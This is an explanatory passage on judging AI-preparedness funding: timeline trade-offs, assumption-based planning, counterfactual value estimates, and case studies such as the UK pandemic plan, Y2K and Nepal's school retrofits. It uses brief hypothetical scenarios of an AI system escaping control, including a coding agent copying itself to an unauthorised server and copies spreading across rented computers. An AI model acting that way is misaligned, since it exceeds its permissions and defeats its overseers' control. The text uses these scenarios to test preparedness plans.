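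Sarma and colleagues also give a case against weighting short timelines too heavily. Money and staff devoted to speculative scenarios cannot go to present problems. Premature or badly designed regulation can burden start-ups more than established firms, obstruct open-source development and hamper people who use AI for defence. It can also discourage research, and nobody can count the discoveries lost as a result. Because these harms are spread out and slow to appear, officials may give them too little weight compared with a disaster for which the public would blame them.

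Early action can even have negative value later. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) explains what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and waiting for better evidence. Acting too early may entrench weak or badly aimed measures. For instance, a firm that has spent heavily on complying with a poor rule may lobby to keep it, leaving the country worse off than with no rule. In that case, *k* in the invented example would be below zero.

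Taken to extremes, this argument can justify almost any amount of spending, because someone can defend each new project by pointing to the same catastrophe. Evaluators can avoid this by asking what the next project would add. If the first 5 units of spending prevented half the harm and the next 5 would prevent only another 2%, the second purchase would cost 5 units to save 0.4 units of harm on average, so it would not be worth making even if all of it kept its value.

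Sarma and colleagues propose choosing actions that are valuable in many scenarios, which is good advice but still relies on the second premise. In one area, they still argue from the unequal harm of the two possible errors. They want policies on security and dangerous capabilities to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would be far worse than building evaluation infrastructure too soon. This seems right for a testing team, which restricts nobody and can move on to new systems. The case is much weaker for licensing rules or emergency powers, which can do damage if introduced too soon.

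### What has to go right

Even a project that passes this test depends on at least five assumptions: that the team will finish in time, that somebody will maintain the work afterwards, that the work will fit the kind of emergency that occurs, that someone with the authority to use it will do so, and that it will not make matters worse by giving people false confidence or creating powers that officials misuse.

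The first assumption makes a project's value depend on the forecast again. Suppose a protocol takes two years to prepare and an institution takes six. The table shows how often each would be ready before AI reached the level that matters, under two invented forecasts.

| Forecast | Arrival within two years | In years three to six | Later | Protocol ready | Institution ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
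| Longer timelines | 20% | 30% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Shorter timelines | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% | 20% |

Both projects are useful whenever AI arrives, if they are ready by then, but the choice between them depends on the forecast. Suppose a finished institution would do twice as much good as a finished protocol. Under the longer timelines, the institution is the better choice, because twice its 50% chance of being ready is more than the protocol's 80%. Under the shorter timelines, the protocol is better, because its 50% chance is more than twice the institution's 20%.

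Ord faced a choice of this kind over whether to write a book on AI risk. A book like that takes about five years to have much effect, including the time to write and publish it, and Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. A book started now would have a roughly 80% chance of being in time, and Ord came to think that the worry about being too late was a weaker argument than it had seemed. In an August 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Ord similarly advised governments to hedge against early AI while building institutions and treaties that may need many years.

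The figures in the table also assume that a finished project stays ready. If the protocol's funding ended after year six and its contact lists and procedures quickly went out of date, it would help only if AI arrived in years three to six. The chance of that is 30% under either forecast, down from 80% under the longer timelines and 50% under the shorter ones. Doubt about the other assumptions lowers the figures too. If maintenance, fit and authority each had a 90% chance of holding, independently of one another, the protocol would be ready and usable in about 58% of cases under the longer timelines instead of 80%.

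### The United Kingdom's influenza plan

The United Kingdom's pandemic plan was ready in time but failed on the other assumptions. Baroness Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024), from the public inquiry into Covid-19 that she chairs, examines how the country had prepared. In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad believed that it was among the best-prepared countries in the world. The Department of Health had published a national strategy in November 2011, more than eight years before Covid-19 arrived. The strategy would have been as relevant to a pandemic in 2013 as to one in 2020, so the department could fairly have called it useful on any timeline.

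Their strategy was for influenza, but they expected that officials could adapt it to other diseases. People in the field called this "ready for flu, ready for anything". The national risk assessments had only two scenarios for new human diseases. In the 2019 version, an influenza pandemic killed 820,000 people, while an outbreak of some other emerging disease killed 200. Officials had based the smaller scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003, although their expert advisory committee had cautioned that it could say little more about the likelihood or impact of such a disease. Nobody had planned for a coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza.

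Besides preparing for the wrong disease, the strategy assumed that containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible. It therefore planned to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in the first 15 weeks. Planners gave little thought to stopping the spread, so the country had no system for testing people and tracing their contacts that it could expand to pandemic scale. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry that this was a much bigger error than planning for the wrong virus. Hancock had an interest in blaming the doctrine because he had been in office for eighteen months without changing it, but Hallett also lists the neglect of prevention among the strategy's main flaws.

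The government did not maintain the strategy either. Officials noted in November 2018, and again a year later, that it needed a "refresh", by which they meant only minor changes. When the pandemic came, ministers largely abandoned the strategy and improvised. They had the legal authority to order people to stay at home, but the strategy relied on voluntary compliance and treated compulsion as a last resort. According to the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse, there were no guidelines for when to impose a lockdown and no clear expectations of what it would achieve.

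False confidence made these problems harder to see. Risk assessments between 2008 and 2019 repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS, so anyone who believed them had less reason to write one. When Hallett asked the government for the plan, she received only interim plans that individual health agencies had written for their own use, and she was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

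Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's civil emergencies secretariat, offered a reasonable defence, saying that nobody could plan for everything and that the secretariat lacked the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios. An inquiry can also easily identify the missing scenario once everybody knows which disease came. But Hallett argues that the coronavirus diseases SARS and MERS had made a larger coronavirus outbreak foreseeable. The complaint about prevention did not depend on hindsight, because Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, had written to the prime minister about it in October 2013 and raised it with officials twice more in 2014.

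Hallett recommends planning for a range of diseases and responses, and agrees with a later chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, that important plans should carry an expiry date. According to HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy*, the government published a replacement for the 2011 strategy in March 2026, backed by about £1 billion of investment in health protection. The UK government now promises tested plans for the five main routes by which infections spread, rather than for one disease. These assumptions are broader and should be easier to adapt, though no pandemic has yet tested them.

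An AI containment plan could fail in the same way if it was designed for one escaped system in one company's data centre, but the emergency involved thousands of copies on rented computers in several countries. The plan would be just as unsuitable if the emergency came ten years earlier or later. Checking that a project is useful on any timeline therefore rules out only one of the ways it could fail.

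### Assumption-Based Planning

A method for finding such weaknesses existed well before the 2011 strategy. RAND researchers developed Assumption-Based Planning for the US Army, which had been planning up to thirty years ahead by extending current trends. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) explains that users of the method start with an existing plan and identify the assumptions behind it. Lempert later made the method part of Robust Decision Making.

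The analysts first list the plan's assumptions and identify the load-bearing ones, whose failure would force a significant change of plan. Next they ask which assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event within the planning period could make them fail. For each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable, they look for signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions.

In a later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar explains signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions using the example of a dinner date on a restaurant patio. A signpost is an event or threshold that shows an assumption is failing, such as a morning forecast of rain. A shaping action makes the assumption more likely to hold, such as taking an unreliable car to the garage beforehand. A hedging action prepares for the assumption to fail, such as asking a neighbour whether you could borrow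 their car if yours breaks down. Hedging actions are usually harder to think of, because planners have to imagine that their plan has already gone wrong.

The table applies the method to the containment plan from the beginning of this reference. The entries are illustrations.

| Load-bearing assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team finishes in time | AI systems reach an ability that the team did not expect until after its deadline | Hire more staff | Issue a two-page interim plan in the first month |
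| Somebody maintains the plan | A named contact leaves and nobody updates the list within a month | Include ten years of upkeep in the budget | Train a second agency to take over |
| The plan fits the emergency | A smaller incident occurs that none of its scenarios covers | Few are available | Keep technical staff who can improvise |
| Officials have the power to act | A court narrows the law on which the plan relies | Pass clearer legislation | Agree voluntary shutdown procedures with companies |
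| The plan does no harm | Ministers cite it as a reason to cut other safeguards | Put time limits on emergency powers | Let an independent body suspend those powers |

Sarma and colleagues warn against letting signs of AI progress trigger automatic responses, so a signpost here is a reason to review the plan.

The most dangerous assumptions are often the ones nobody has written down. In Dewar's example, the person planning the dinner may never ask whether the guest eats seafood. Planners can also create new assumptions when they solve a problem. A company that decides to rebuild its factory may then depend on interest rates staying stable for three years. Success can hide assumptions too, because people stop questioning whatever has worked. Dewar suggests showing the list of assumptions to outsiders and inviting them to add to it. In the pandemic case, an outsider might well have asked why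 the list included "we cannot stop the virus from spreading".

There is little evidence that the method works. Dewar reports that a typical application uncovers at least one or two important unstated assumptions, often to the planners' amazement. In late 2000 a manufacturing company used it and found that its plans assumed continued economic growth, but the market turned before the company had fully considered the alternative. Dewar and colleagues concede that no short-term test can prove a planning method effective, and that following a plan over time can't either without a competing plan for comparison. They judge the method by whether planners find it useful, which is a weak test because planners can find a comforting exercise useful. Still, the method takes little effort, and a funder can ask any applicant for a list of load-bearing assumptions. An applicant who cannot produce one has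 probably not thought about how the project could fail.

### Agreement between people with opposed forecasts

Another way to check whether a project depends on a forecast is to ask people whose forecasts differ widely. Two groups tried this in late 2025 in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, expect AI to transform the world radically, probably within a decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect its effects to spread gradually, as electricity's did.

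The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls its disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic" and predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself in a loop that greatly increases its abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter that better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside AI systems, such as slow adoption. They add that if their view is wrong, it is more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

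Even so, the two groups agreed that developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should test systems during and after training, and that whistleblowers should have stronger protection. They also want governments to build technical expertise, and they oppose giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems. They consider many such steps sensible in any possible future.

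If people who disagree about the speed of AI progress all support an auditing scheme, its appeal probably does not depend on that dispute, so their agreement is evidence of robustness. The statement is more convincing because it grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025 where participants tried to find strong near-term disagreements and were surprised when they failed.

However, the participants failed to find near-term disagreements because they had similar expectations for the next few years. All of them thought that "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can but faster and cheaper, would probably not arrive before 2029. The three who wrote *AI 2027* gave medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035. So the participants mostly expected there to be time to train auditors and hire government experts. Their agreement is good evidence that these policies would help if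 strong AGI arrived in 2033 or much later, but weaker evidence that they would help if it arrived in 2027.

Opposing groups can both be wrong about something they agree on, and some of those shared expectations already look doubtful. The two groups agreed that AI would probably not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, which counts against this, though people may disagree about whether it worked independently. Kokotajlo and Lifland have also since moved their own forecasts earlier.

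People with different forecasts can also support the same policy but disagree about how much it is worth. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can control AI systems without first solving alignment, the problem of making AI act in line with human values. *AI 2027* expects controls other than alignment to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. Both sides want auditors, but one might regard them as a main defence and the other as a stopgap, so they could reasonably disagree about how much to spend on them.

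The list also leaves out the policies that divide them. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that Larsen and colleagues were calling for an international deal in which the United States and China would accept a verified slowdown, so that development would take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about the speed of development, because they think most harm arises when people deploy AI and that there are many opportunities to prevent it then. If Larsen is right, a slowdown could be worth more than everything on the shared list. A funder who supports only what both groups accept will fund fairly cheap measures that mainly gather information, and will miss any bet that depends on a forecast but belongs in a good portfolio.

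Agreement does help a project keep its funding, though. Governments and funders change their minds about timelines, sometimes within months, and a project that only one group supports may lose its money when they do. An evaluation team that both groups want is more likely to keep its staff long enough to be useful.

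## Estimating what would have happened without the work

Wide support helps a project keep its funding but also makes it more likely that somebody else would have paid. If three funders were willing to support an evaluation team, the one who did so changed very little, however good the team is. To estimate a grant's counterfactual impact, a funder has to ask whether someone else would have paid for the work, whether someone else would have done it, and whether an emergency would go worse without it.

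### Who else would have paid or done the work

Whether work would have been funded anyway, whether someone else would have done something similar, and whether it changes outcomes are questions that can have different answers. Suppose a foundation pays a team to write an emergency protocol. If a second foundation was ready to pay the same team, the protocol would have existed anyway, and the grant's impact is whatever the second foundation's freed money achieved elsewhere. If no other funder was interested but a ministry was about to write a similar protocol, the grant bought a duplicate. If no one else would have funded the team or written a similar protocol, the protocol exists only because of the grant, but it may still make no difference in an emergency.

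The impacts of a project's funders can add up to more or less than the project's value. Suppose a protocol worth $60 million needs two grants and would fail if either were missing. Each funder can truthfully claim the full $60 million as its impact, so their claims add up to $120 million. If instead either funder would have covered the whole cost alone, neither has any impact by the same reasoning, although the protocol is still worth $60 million. The calculation helps a funder decide whether to give, but it is a poor way to divide credit, and grantmakers do dispute each other's claims.

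Often somebody else would have done the work later, so the grant only speeds it up and is worth only what the extra years are worth. Suppose an emergency is equally likely in each of the next ten years, and another team would have finished the same protocol three years after this one. The grant matters only if the emergency comes during those three years, so it has 30% of the value it would have had if nobody else had ever written a protocol. If nearly all the danger fell in those three years, the grant would have nearly all of that value. So people with short timelines should care much less about whether a grant creates work or only speeds it up.

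### A formula for the value of the work

A simple formula combines the three counterfactual questions with the size of the danger:

value = chance of the event × chance the work is used × improvement in the response × loss at stake × chance nobody else would have supplied it

The improvement is the extra share of the loss that responders prevent because they have the work. If they would have prevented 30% of the loss without a protocol and 50% with it, the improvement is 20 percentage points. The last term is the chance that nobody else would have supplied the work, which depends on both other funders and other teams. If there is an 80% chance that no one else would have paid for the work and, in that case, a 75% chance that no other team would have done it, the last term is 60%.

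All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| Chance the work is used if the event happens | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| Improvement in the response | 2 points | 20 points | 40 points |
| Loss at stake | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Chance nobody else would have supplied it | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| **Value** | **$40,000** | **$60 million** | **$864 million** |

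With the middle inputs, the expected loss is 10% of $10 billion, or $1 billion. The work has a 50% chance of being used and would then prevent a fifth of the loss, so its expected benefit is $100 million. There is a 60% chance that nobody else would have supplied it, which reduces the benefit attributable to the project to $60 million. If the project costs $2 million, it looks well worth funding. With the low inputs, the expected benefit is less than one analyst's annual salary.

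The high estimate is 21,600 times the low one, even though the loss stays fixed and none of the inputs looks absurd. This ratio overstates the practical uncertainty a little, because all four uncertain inputs are unlikely to be low together. If the inputs are independent and each is equally likely to be low, middle or high, the average value is about $75 million. But anyone who wants a particular answer can get it by adjusting each input slightly, so a funder should ask for the inputs as well as the total.

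In the table, the chance of the event varies 30-fold, and the other inputs together vary 720-fold. Even if the funder knew that the chance was exactly 10%, the value could be anything from $400,000 to $288 million. Much of this uncertainty is easier to reduce than uncertainty about AI. A funder can ask other funders what they would support, and can learn about the improvement by testing the plan.

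Multiplying averages can also mislead when the inputs are related. Suppose half of the possible emergencies would cost $1 billion and half $19 billion, so the average is still $10 billion. If the protocol improves the response by 40 points in the small emergencies and does nothing in the large ones, the average improvement is still 20 points. But the protocol then saves an average of $200 million when responders use it, instead of $2 billion, and its value falls from $60 million to $6 million. This seems a real danger for AI preparedness, since plans probably work best in emergencies that most resemble ordinary incidents.

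### Ranking projects without a forecast

When two projects address the same event, the chance of the event and the loss at stake appear in both calculations and cancel out. Suppose the protocol competes with a hotline. Responders would use the hotline 80% of the time, it would improve the response by 5 points, and there is a 90% chance that it would not exist otherwise. Multiplying the remaining three terms gives 0.06 for the protocol and 0.036 for the hotline, so the protocol is worth about 1.7 times as much whether the chance of the event is 1% or 30%. If the projects cost the same, two funders with opposite views about AI should rank them in the same order.

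Whether either is worth funding still depends on the forecast. If each costs $10 million, the protocol is worth funding only if the chance of the event is above about 1.7%, and the hotline only if it is above about 2.8%. At 1% neither would be worth funding, and at 10% both would. A rough forecast is often enough to decide, though. If the protocol cost $2 million, it would be worth funding at any probability above a third of 1%.

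The probability of an emergency cancels out of the comparison only if both projects are also ready in time. Suppose the hotline opens within weeks but the protocol takes two years, and half the chance of an emergency falls within those two years. The protocol's value halves, and the hotline becomes the better choice. The funder can still ignore the total probability of an emergency, but not how it is spread over time. The probabilities also don't cancel when the projects address different events, so the funder cannot use this method to rank a plan for AI-assisted cyberattacks against a plan for an escaped system.

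### The preparedness paradox and the year-2000 problem

It is especially hard to establish whether an emergency would have gone worse without the work, because preparation that limits the damage can also make the danger look small and the work look like a waste of money, an effect known as the preparedness paradox.

The usual example is the Y2K computer problem. Many programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, estimated that the United States had spent $100 billion on the problem. Hundreds of faults appeared after midnight on January 1, 2000, but people fixed most of them quickly and none caused serious disruption. In a radio interview on WEKU's website (2024), the historian Zachary Loeb said that if you do what a crisis requires, people will often remember it "as being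 a joke". *New Initials, Old Issues* (Loeb, 2026) treats Y2K as a challenge that people successfully met.

The economist John Quiggin, a public sceptic before the event, thinks most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) compares the English-speaking countries, which spent heavily, with others that did much less. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and Italian repairs covered only critical systems. Eastern Europe and many poorer countries almost ignored the problem. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany around the new year, and the United States and Australia planned to withdraw non-essential embassy staff from some countries. None of these places had serious trouble, and neither did small businesses and schools that had done nothing.

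There are several objections to this comparison:

- Italy spent less, but it did not spend nothing. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, reports estimates of 1999 spending per telephone line, a crude way to adjust for how much each country relied on digital systems. They were $195 in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela.
- Countries that started late benefited from other people's work. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out that suppliers released their software patches worldwide. Thomas adds that analysts had expected repairs to cost over $4 per line of code by 1998, but automated tools cut the cost to a few cents.
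- Some of the preparation was hard to see from abroad. The Senate committee thought it had underestimated how much repair work countries did in the last two months of 1999, how much multinational companies did at their foreign sites, and how well backup plans such as manual operation would work.
- Countries under-reported their problems. The committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of them. Its chairman, Robert Bennett, said that many people abroad were simply embarrassed, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

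Quiggin anticipated the argument that countries that did little could rely on work done elsewhere, and gave two replies. First, advocates of the spending had said that engineers must check vast numbers of individual devices, which nobody in another country could do for them. Second, if relying on others worked, Australia could have copied Italy and saved most of its estimated A$12 billion. The first reply is strong for the chips inside lifts and factory equipment, but weaker for ordinary business software, where one supplier's patch could protect thousands of customers. Early forecasts were that 2–3% of the chips would fail, but by late 1999 tests suggested 0.001%.

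His point about Australia is also right but limited, because not every country could have waited for someone else to write the patches. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the value of one more country's spending than about the value of the whole effort. The same problem would arise with AI. A hospital that never prepared for failures in its AI system might stay safe because the developer fixed the model for every customer. Comparing it with a well-prepared hospital would then make preparation look useless.

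Tests before the deadline provide better evidence, because they show what particular systems would have done without repairs. In 1997 Chrysler turned the clocks at one of its plants forward to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down, and nobody could get in or out. A Swedish nuclear operator ran the same test in 1998, and the computers shut down the reactor. Other tests found few faults. According to figures Thomas quotes, the food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers, of which 83 used dates and only about three had a fault.

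Thomas also describes something close to a controlled comparison. At the end of 1996, a leap-year bug shut down an aluminium plant and damaged its equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania had the same software, but its operators received a warning in time to override the software by hand, which saved millions of dollars. This is unusually direct evidence that sharing incident reports is valuable.

Quiggin's alternative was to repair critical systems thoroughly and "fix on failure" everywhere else. Fixing on failure works when people notice the failure. In one British case that Thomas describes, software in nine hospitals miscalculated pregnant women's ages after the date change, and more than 150 women received wrong test results. Nobody found the fault until a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies born with Down's syndrome. Slightly wrong medical advice from an AI system could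 go unnoticed in the same way, unlike a crash.

The repairs to critical systems were probably worth a great deal, and much of the general checking probably was not. Nobody can say how the money was split between them, because governments made little effort to find out. Australia's official report on its programme was 17 pages long and contained no cost-benefit analysis. The people who knew the most also had an interest in the answer. Thomas had led an international Y2K consulting business for Deloitte, and the Senate committee was judging an effort it had promoted. The committee defended the spending based on what it knew in 1998 and early 1999. That is a fair standard for the original decision, but not for continuing to spend in the same way after the results of the chip tests came back.

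The committee quotes the US Commerce Department's view that some of the spending may have involved "shifting forward" software and hardware investments that would have happened eventually. Y2K work should therefore be credited with modernising American computers only for the years gained, and estimates of wasted money should exclude what companies would have spent on new computers anyway.

When nothing goes wrong, people who spent too much can also escape blame. Quiggin points out that officials who recommended a full programme ran little risk, because they could always attribute the lack of problems to its success.

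### Counting lives saved in strengthened schools

*Shedding light on avoided disasters* (Lallemant, Rabonza and colleagues, 2022) describes four ways successful work stays invisible: a larger disaster hides it, its success leaves nothing to see, the event has not happened yet, or the outcome depended on luck. To measure the harm prevented, the paper proposes estimating "probabilistic lives saved", and applies the idea to a cyclone evacuation in India and to school buildings in Nepal.

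The Nepalese case shows how the method works. Engineers began strengthening schools against earthquakes in 1997 and had finished 300 by April 2015, when a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck. None of the 300 collapsed or needed major repairs. *Learning From Success, Not Catastrophe* (Rabonza, Lin and Lallemant, 2022) uses data on 70 of them in the Kathmandu Valley. It estimates deaths in each building by multiplying the number of people inside on a school day by the chance that the building would collapse and by an assumed 20% death rate in a collapse. It does this twice, first with collapse probabilities for strengthened buildings and then with those for ordinary ones.

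In the model, 25 people died without the strengthening and none died with it, so the study estimates that the work saved about 25 lives. A different map of the shaking raised the estimate to 68, but the study describes the first map as more accurate.

However, the earthquake struck on a Saturday, when the schools were almost empty. The 25 lives are those that the work would have saved if school had been in session. Schools in Nepal are in session for about 15% of the hours in a year, so the work would be expected to save about four lives in an earthquake of this size at a random time. The Saturday timing does not make the strengthening less worthwhile, since the engineers could not choose when the earthquake would strike.

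The absence of collapses is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The 70 buildings held an average of 134 people, so 25 deaths at a 20% death rate correspond to roughly one collapsed school. If the model is right, there was about a 40% chance that all 70 would have stayed up even without strengthening. The record of all 300 schools is more impressive, but to learn much from it we would need to know how similar schools nearby fared without the work.

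Rabonza and colleagues also estimated the benefit of strengthening all 5,029 schools in their database. They simulated 100,000 years of earthquakes and found that strengthening the schools would reduce average deaths from 13 a year to one. At that rate, strengthening 70 typical schools would save one life about every six years. This figure is more useful to a funder deciding in advance, but unlike the estimate for 2015, it depends on the probability of earthquakes.

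Neither estimate accounts for whether someone else would have done the work. Nepal's government now aims to bring schools nationwide up to a minimum standard by 2030. If it would have reached the same schools anyway, the early programme only got the work done sooner, though the earthquake struck during the years gained. The method also involves choosing a measure that people already regard as a success and imagining a worse outcome without it. Rabonza and colleagues want to encourage politicians who invest in safety, which is a worthy aim, but a funder should also apply the method to ordinary and disappointing projects and be prepared to find no benefit.

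Most AI preparedness work lacks the data for this kind of estimate. Engineers can calculate how likely a brick school is to collapse at a given level of shaking because many schools have been through earthquakes. Nobody has comparable figures for how often a ministry fails to contain an escaped AI system, with or without a protocol. The method would suit harms that happen often, such as AI-assisted fraud. A bank could run a new detection system on a random half of its accounts and compare losses between the two halves. For rare emergencies, an estimate of lives saved would be no more reliable than the guesses behind it, though it might look more scientific.

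### How near misses could have been worse

In *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* (2019), the catastrophe risk analyst Gordon Woo proposes starting from events that did happen and asking how they could have been worse. He describes an exercise in which a group chooses a real event and each person in turn suggests a plausible change that would have increased the loss, perhaps by 10%, until nobody can think of another. Woo argues that people rarely consider how events could have been worse because they attach too much weight to what happened, and because after a disaster they naturally think about how it could have gone better.

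His best-known example begins with an EgyptAir flight from New York that its pilot deliberately crashed into the Atlantic in October 1999. The loss would have been greater if the aircraft had come down near the coast and hit fishing boats, and greater still if it had fallen on Queens soon after take-off. The pilot could also have turned back and flown into a Manhattan skyscraper. According to an aide, Osama bin Laden had the same thought when he heard about the crash. In 1994, hijackers had already planned to bring an airliner down over the Eiffel Tower.

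Woo, however, chose the steps knowing where they had to end. A group doing the same exercise in 1999 could have developed dozens of other scenarios from the crash, and could not have learned from the exercise which to worry about, because it doesn't produce probabilities. Scientists can get both scenarios and probabilities where they have a good simulator. Woo cites a study that ran a climate model many times for the years 1981 to 2015 and found a 7% chance each winter that at least one month would break the rainfall record in south-east England.

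The search can also show which response measures mattered, because participants can imagine the event without something that helped. A workshop in Singapore in August 2019, with 28 participants, began with the 2016 earthquake in Ecuador. They asked what would have happened if the government had not called in the army, a controversial choice in a country with a history of military rule. They concluded that rescue and evacuation would have been much less efficient without the army's air ambulances and other resources, and that a large aftershock could have killed more people. *Downward counterfactual analysis of multi-risk cascades* extends the approach to events that could set off a chain of further losses.

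This method carries over to AI better than the school study does, because one well-documented incident is enough to begin. Suppose a coding agent copies itself to an unauthorised server and an engineer notices within an hour. The incident would have been worse on a Friday night, or if the alert had gone to somebody who had left the company, or if the same agent had been running at forty other firms. For each variation, the funder can ask whether the proposed hotline or protocol would have stopped things getting worse. If the applicants cannot find any version of the incident in which their project helps, it would probably improve the response very little. Finding such a version shows the funder how the project might help, but not how often it would.

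Detailed incident records are the main thing missing. Companies may not want to publish embarrassing near misses, just as governments did not want to report their Y2K problems. Incident reporting could therefore help developers avoid repeating mistakes and help funders judge other preparedness projects.

### Tracing influence on policy

Much preparedness work aims to change what a government does, and each law is passed only once. Befani (2016) argues that the usual methods for estimating a project's net effect cannot capture everything that goes into a policy change. Evaluators should instead establish whether a clearly defined process of change took place. They can do this by process tracing, which means setting out how the project is supposed to have caused the outcome and looking for the evidence each step would have left.

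Some traces are more informative than others, and an article abstract on MandE News distinguishes three kinds of test. A claim must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but passing does not prove it. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports the claim, while failing weakens it only slightly. A straw-in-the-wind test slightly raises or lowers confidence in the claim.

In an invented example, a think tank says its draft led to a clause on AI emergencies in a new law. An evaluator initially gives this claim a 50% chance of being true. The hoop test checks whether the officials had the draft before they wrote the clause. Suppose there is a 95% chance of finding that they did if the claim is true, and a 40% chance if it is false. Passing raises the evaluator's confidence to 70%, and failing lowers it to 8%. The smoking-gun test checks whether the clause repeats an odd phrase from the draft.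 Suppose there is a 30% chance of finding the phrase if the claim is true, and a 1% chance if it is false. After a pass on the hoop test, finding the phrase raises confidence from 70% to 99%. Not finding it lowers confidence only to 63%, because officials often rewrite what they borrow.

Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017), in *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, developed a version called contribution tracing, which combines these tests with explicit measures of confidence. They apply it to a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. Punton and Welle, in *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns*, discuss Oxfam's part in the same cause, along with an index of governments' commitment to fighting hunger that was meant to change policy in Tanzania. Setting the criteria explicitly helps mainly by making it harder for evaluators to treat weak evidence, such as a friendly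 email, as proof of success. This works best if they choose the tests before seeing the evidence. The probabilities are still judgements, and someone who thought officials often used the unusual phrase would reach a different answer.

The last step in Oxfam's *Process Tracing*, a draft protocol for its own evaluations, is to give the project a "contribution score" for each outcome. A funder should not read this score as a measure of how much the project improved the response, or as the chance that nobody else would have done the work. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* says the method can explain how and why a cause produced an effect but "cannot estimate the net effect of an intervention".

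Process tracing suits AI policy work well because it requires only drafts, dates, emails and officials who are willing to talk, so it can be done even if no emergency has happened. A funder can ask a grantee at the start to say what influence it expects to have and to keep records that would show it. But even a funder who is 99% sure that a ministry took a clause from a think tank may have no idea whether the ministry would have written a similar one on its own a year later.

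## Measuring institutional capacity by proxy

Funders can seldom observe how much a project would improve an emergency response, so they judge institutional capacity by proxies such as budgets, training courses or published plans. A proxy is less trustworthy when more steps separate it from performance in an emergency, or when somebody gains by making it look good.

### From money to performance

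The table lists five levels of measure, from easiest to collect to most informative. Its example is an invented government team that tests AI systems.

| Level | Example | What has to be true as well |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A budget of £50 million and 80 testers | The money buys the right skills and equipment, and the team uses them |
| Activities | Monthly training and regular meetings with developers | People learn what they will need and remember it |
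| Outputs | An emergency plan and a testing standard | Staff can do what the documents describe |
| Demonstrated capability | The team finds flaws that somebody has hidden in a test model | The real emergency resembles the test, and officials act on what the team finds |
| Performance in a real event | The team spots a dangerous model, and the developer withdraws it in time | The success was not luck, and the next emergency resembles this one |

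Every step weakens the inference. Suppose each of the first four conditions independently has a 70% chance of holding. A team that has demonstrated its capability then has a 70% chance of performing well in a real event, while a team that has only money and staff has a 24% chance, because all four conditions must hold.

Jackson's *The Problem of Measuring Emergency Preparedness* (RAND, 2008) reviewed how the United States assessed its readiness for disasters in the years after September 11, 2001. Many assessments counted what was easiest to count, such as plans, trained responders and stocks of equipment. Jackson points out that these counts show only the most a response could achieve in theory. If a fire service owns 100 sets of breathing apparatus, no more than 100 people can work in contaminated air at once, and far fewer will manage it if the filters are out of date or nobody has trained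 with the sets. Input counts therefore work like hoop tests in process tracing, which a claim must pass but which do not prove it. A shortage of inputs is good evidence that a response will fail, but plentiful inputs are only weak evidence that it will succeed.

Outputs have a similar weakness. Two cities can both count as having an emergency plan even if one planned carefully and the other wrote something to satisfy a requirement and never opened it again. Checklists also miss the capacity that agencies lose as staff forget their training for rare events, such as a bioterrorist attack, and as key people leave and take their knowledge with them. The total number of people an agency has ever trained never falls, even if fewer of them could still do the job.

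A test of local health departments shows how widely outputs and capability can differ. Jackson takes the example from a 2007 review by Christopher Nelson, Nicole Lurie and Jeffery Wasserman. Of 19 US departments, 18 said they had a process for receiving and responding to urgent calls at any time. When researchers tested the departments, only 2 of the 19 consistently met the required standard.

The departments' answers were almost useless for predicting which ones met the standard. Two of the 19 departments (10.5%) met it, as did at most two of the 18 that said yes (11.1%). The departments were not necessarily lying, since a department can have a written process even if nobody answers the phone on a Sunday night.

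Those 19 departments were a convenience sample, chosen because they were easy to reach, so the same proportion may not hold nationally. "Consistently" is also a strict standard, and some of the other 17 departments may have handled most of their calls. But people running an AI incident hotline make a similar promise, and a funder who only asks them whether it operates around the clock will probably get a similarly unreliable answer.

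### How rewards spoil a measure

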